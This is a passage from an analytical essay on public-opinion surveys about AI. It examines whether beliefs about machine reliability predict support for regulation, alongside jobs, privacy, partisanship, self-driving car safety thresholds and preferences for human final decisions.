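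### Beliefs and policies in the same people

To test whether a belief about AI leads to a demand for oversight, researchers need to measure both in the same people. Otherwise they might find that half of a country thinks AI is unreliable and half wants it regulated, without knowing how much the two groups overlap.

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for the Centre for the Governance of AI. They asked how much respondents supported the development of AI, and found that 41% supported it and 22% opposed it. They then used a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with each of several characteristics while holding the others constant.

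Experience in computer science or programming was one of the strongest predictors of support. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results*, people with such experience scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than otherwise similar people without it. Democrats scored 0.20 higher than Republicans, college graduates 0.18 higher than people with no more than a high school education, and men 0.17 higher than women.

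Programmers were more supportive of developing AI, even though they know better than most people how often software goes wrong. The regression can't show whether beliefs about reliability contributed to this support, because its only predictors were people's backgrounds. Programmers also tend to be better placed to profit from AI, even compared with people on similar incomes. Their support for developing AI doesn't show that they wanted less oversight, since people can want both.

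In the Annenberg survey, views on regulation varied with expectations about AI's impact on the United States. Among people who expected a very negative impact, 83% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. The second figure could easily be off by ten points, because only about 7% of the sample, or roughly 93 people, were that optimistic, but the difference is still large.

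This belief is very broad, however. People count as pessimists whether they expect AI to be bad for the country because it makes things up, will take orders from the wrong people, will escape control or will put accountants out of work. The result could also reflect the reverse relationship, in which people expect worse results from AI because they think the government has neglected it.

More surprisingly, many optimists also wanted regulation. Of those who expected a very positive impact, 53% thought the government had done about the right amount, and very few can have thought it had done too much. The Annenberg Public Policy Center concluded that more pessimistic people are more likely to want regulation, but that they are not the only ones who want it.

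The 2024 Eurobarometer survey comes closer to measuring beliefs about reliability. In it, 53% agreed that robots and AI "can be used to make accurate decisions in the workplace", and 74% thought it important to prohibit fully automated decision-making at work. These add up to 127%, so at least 27% held both views. By the same arithmetic, at least 37% agreed both that machines can make accurate decisions and that they require careful management.

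These people were confident in a machine's accuracy but still wanted oversight. This is evidence against the simplest version of the prediction about infallibility, although believing that AI *can* be used to make accurate decisions is much weaker than believing that it always does. The overlap is also only a minimum, and the two views could still be negatively related, with people who believe AI can be accurate less likely than everyone else to want a ban.

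Across countries, doubt about machines did not consistently go with demand for oversight. Finns were the least likely to think machines could make accurate decisions (32%) and the most likely to want careful management (97%), as one would expect if doubt leads to demands for oversight. Even so, 80% of Finns viewed the use of robots and AI at work positively. Romanians were also unusually unlikely to think machines could make accurate decisions (43%), but they were the least likely to want careful management (67%). National averages can't show whether the people who doubted machines were the same people who wanted careful management, and countries differ in many other ways, including how much people trust whoever would do the managing.

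In the British survey, respondents chose from lists of benefits and concerns for each use of AI, so their answers show more clearly what they thought might go wrong:

| Use of AI | Saw as a benefit | Had as a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting cancer risk from a scan | Less human error (64%) | Overreliance on technology (64%) |
| Facial recognition by police | More accurate than professionals (66%) | False accusations (54%) |
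| Driverless cars | Fewer accidents (34%) | Unreliable (69%) |

At least 28% must have chosen both answers in the first row, and at least 20% both answers in the second. Someone can think that facial recognition is more accurate than a police officer and still worry about false accusations, because a machine can look at far more people. Suppose an officer compares 100 faces with a photograph and wrongly picks out two. A system with a quarter of the officer's error rate that scans 10,000 faces will wrongly pick out 50 people.

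Overreliance was the most common concern for three of the four uses in which AI assesses or identifies people. The Ada Lovelace Institute described it as relying on technology over professional judgement, which is close to what psychologists found in the flight simulator and among chatbot users. Many people therefore seem to know that humans can trust a machine too much, even if they do it themselves. This is the best sign in these surveys that people want human review because they know machines can make mistakes. But the institute did not report whether people concerned about overreliance were more likely than others to want laws or appeals.

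These surveys do not test whether the three main beliefs are linked to policy preferences. None reports whether people who picture a chatbot as a database want less checking than people who know it predicts words, or whether people who expect machines to rebel are more likely to want a pause. A better study would ask the same people how often they think AI is wrong, whether it can do anything its makers did not intend, and whether it might act against human control. It would then ask them about policies that have drawbacks and that suit one belief better than another. Researchers could also change people's beliefs and see whether their policy preferences change, for instance by adding questions about regulation to the experiment in which people watched one of three videos about language models.

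### Jobs, privacy, party and companies

People may also want AI regulated for reasons that have little to do with how machines work. The clearest evidence comes from Sacchi and Buzzelli, who described different consequences of workplace AI to respondents and asked how strictly the government should regulate it. People wanted the strictest rules when jobs would disappear without any extra profit for the firm, and support for strict rules fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. The scenarios shifted opinion across the whole political spectrum and mattered more than ideology.

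An accurate machine can replace more workers than an unreliable one, so someone worried about jobs might want stricter rules because AI works well. In that case, greater faith in machines would increase demand for regulation, rather than reduce it as the belief in their infallibility is predicted to do.

Fear for jobs doesn't fully explain support for careful management, though. In the Eurobarometer surveys, the share who agreed that the technology steals people's jobs was 70% in both 2012 and 2014, about 72% in 2017 and 66% in 2024. Agreement that it needs careful management fell from each survey to the next, even between 2014 and 2017, when worry about jobs grew slightly. These differences are small, and the statements covered only robots at first and later covered robots and AI.

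Concern about privacy may well be another reason the public wants oversight. In the Eurobarometer survey, 82% wanted rules to protect workers' privacy, a larger share than wanted to prohibit fully automated decisions. Gottfried and colleagues found that about seven in ten Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expected it to make it more secure. In Britain, the share concerned that police facial recognition would gather and share their information rose from 38% to 56% between the two surveys, a bigger increase than in the demand for laws.

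When the European Commission asked what held people back from using AI, privacy or data protection came first, at 39%, and accuracy came second, according to Digital Watch's *Child safety concerns dominate Europe's digital agenda*. Privacy is a separate concern from reliability, since a completely reliable machine can still pass a patient's records to an insurer. The title of Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026) suggests that many people object to the companies.

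The first British survey, reported by the Alan Turing Institute, measured how concerned people were about different organisations producing AI that assesses claims for welfare benefits. It found that 66% of people were concerned about private companies, 51% about other government bodies, 46% about charities and other not-for-profit organisations, and 42% about university researchers. The AI had the same purpose each time, so the 24-point gap between companies and universities must mostly reflect who was making it. Few people can have thought that a company's software was more likely to rebel, though some may have expected universities to write better software.

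The literal-obedience belief would predict this pattern. If a machine does what its makers want, whether people trust it should depend on who made it. But people could distrust a company that profits from rejecting claims whatever they believe about machines. They might also distrust a private contractor that did the same job with pen and paper.

Answers about government also depend heavily on who is in power. In the Pew surveys, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in 2026, while among Democrats it rose by 20 points to 74%. The most likely reason is that Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden as president, not that Democrats had changed their minds about how computers work. Who is president could also affect answers to the Annenberg question about whether the government has done too little. Employed Democrats were also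 more worried than employed Republicans about losing their job or hours to AI (50% against 32%), so the difference between the parties may be partly about work.

Party can't be the whole explanation, since most Republicans also thought the government had done too little. Distrust of a particular president can't explain why 72% of people in the UK said laws would make them more comfortable. So far, there is better evidence that concern about jobs and distrust of companies influence what people want than there is for any of the three beliefs about machines, partly because researchers have studied those two more directly.

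People who are more likely to suffer from a machine's mistakes have more reason to want protection. In the second British survey, 39% of the public were concerned about police facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. False accusations worried 54% of the public, compared with 66% of Black people and 62% of Asian people. Studies have found that such systems classify darker-skinned women less accurately than white men. The groups may well have had similar ideas of how the technology works but different expectations of whom it would misidentify.

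### How much safer than a person

People can be dissatisfied with a machine even when it makes fewer mistakes than they do. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), a set of experiments on self-driving cars, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found that people were reluctant to use the cars unless the cars met extremely high safety standards. The paper attributes this reluctance partly to algorithm aversion and partly to drivers' belief that they are better than average.

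Some invented numbers illustrate the second reason. Suppose that over some long distance an average driver has ten crashes and a self-driving car has six. Anna thinks she is a much better driver than most and would have four. To her, a car that is 40% safer than the average driver looks 50% more dangerous than driving herself. If most drivers think as Anna does, many of them will be wrong about their own driving, and most will turn down a car that would reduce the total number of crashes.

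Anna's refusal applies to her own car, so she might not want the government to ban everyone else's. When she crosses the road, the average driver's skill matters more to her than her own driving skill. A regulator could therefore reasonably allow cars that many people would not yet choose to ride in.

People can have fair reasons to demand more of machines than of human drivers. A drunk driver endangers the people nearby, but a software fault could affect every car running that software at the same time. It may also be unclear who is to blame. In the British survey, 66% were concerned about who would be accountable for driverless cars' mistakes. On the other hand, if driverless cars really would have six crashes for every ten that human drivers have, each year of delay means crashes that the cars would have avoided.

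### Who should have the last word

Many people want a human to make the final decision even if the machine is more accurate. In 2024, the British researchers told respondents that many AI systems aim to make decisions "faster and more accurately than is possible for a human", but that nobody may be able to explain how. Only 8% then said accuracy was more important than an explanation, and 37% wanted humans always to decide. Wanting humans always to decide was the most common answer among people aged 55 and over, while those under 35 were most likely to say that an explanation should sometimes come first.

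The option about humans combined two demands, that a person should make the decision and that the person should be able to explain it. Some respondents may have cared only about the explanation. Humans also do not always explain their decisions well. A bank manager who turns down a loan may give a reason that had little to do with the refusal.

People want more human involvement when more is at stake. In the Eurobarometer survey, 78% took a negative view of using digital technologies to fire workers automatically, but only 44% objected to using them to allocate tasks or manage shifts, and 67% approved of using them to improve workers' safety. Losing a job is harder to undo than a bad shift pattern, which someone can fix the next week.

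In later experiments on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use a flawed forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Perhaps a right of appeal works in a similar way. Most people would never use it, but they would know that the machine's decision was not final.

A human with the last word might not catch the machine's mistakes. The students in the flight simulator could overrule their automated aid at any time but usually followed its wrong instructions, even when the researchers told them to verify each one. A caseworker who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day may be in a similar position, especially if disagreeing means extra paperwork. Appeals have an advantage over routine approval because the person appealing already thinks the decision is wrong and has a reason to look for the error. But that advantage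 depends on people finding out that a machine was involved, and in Britain only 18% had heard that AI could assess eligibility for welfare benefits.
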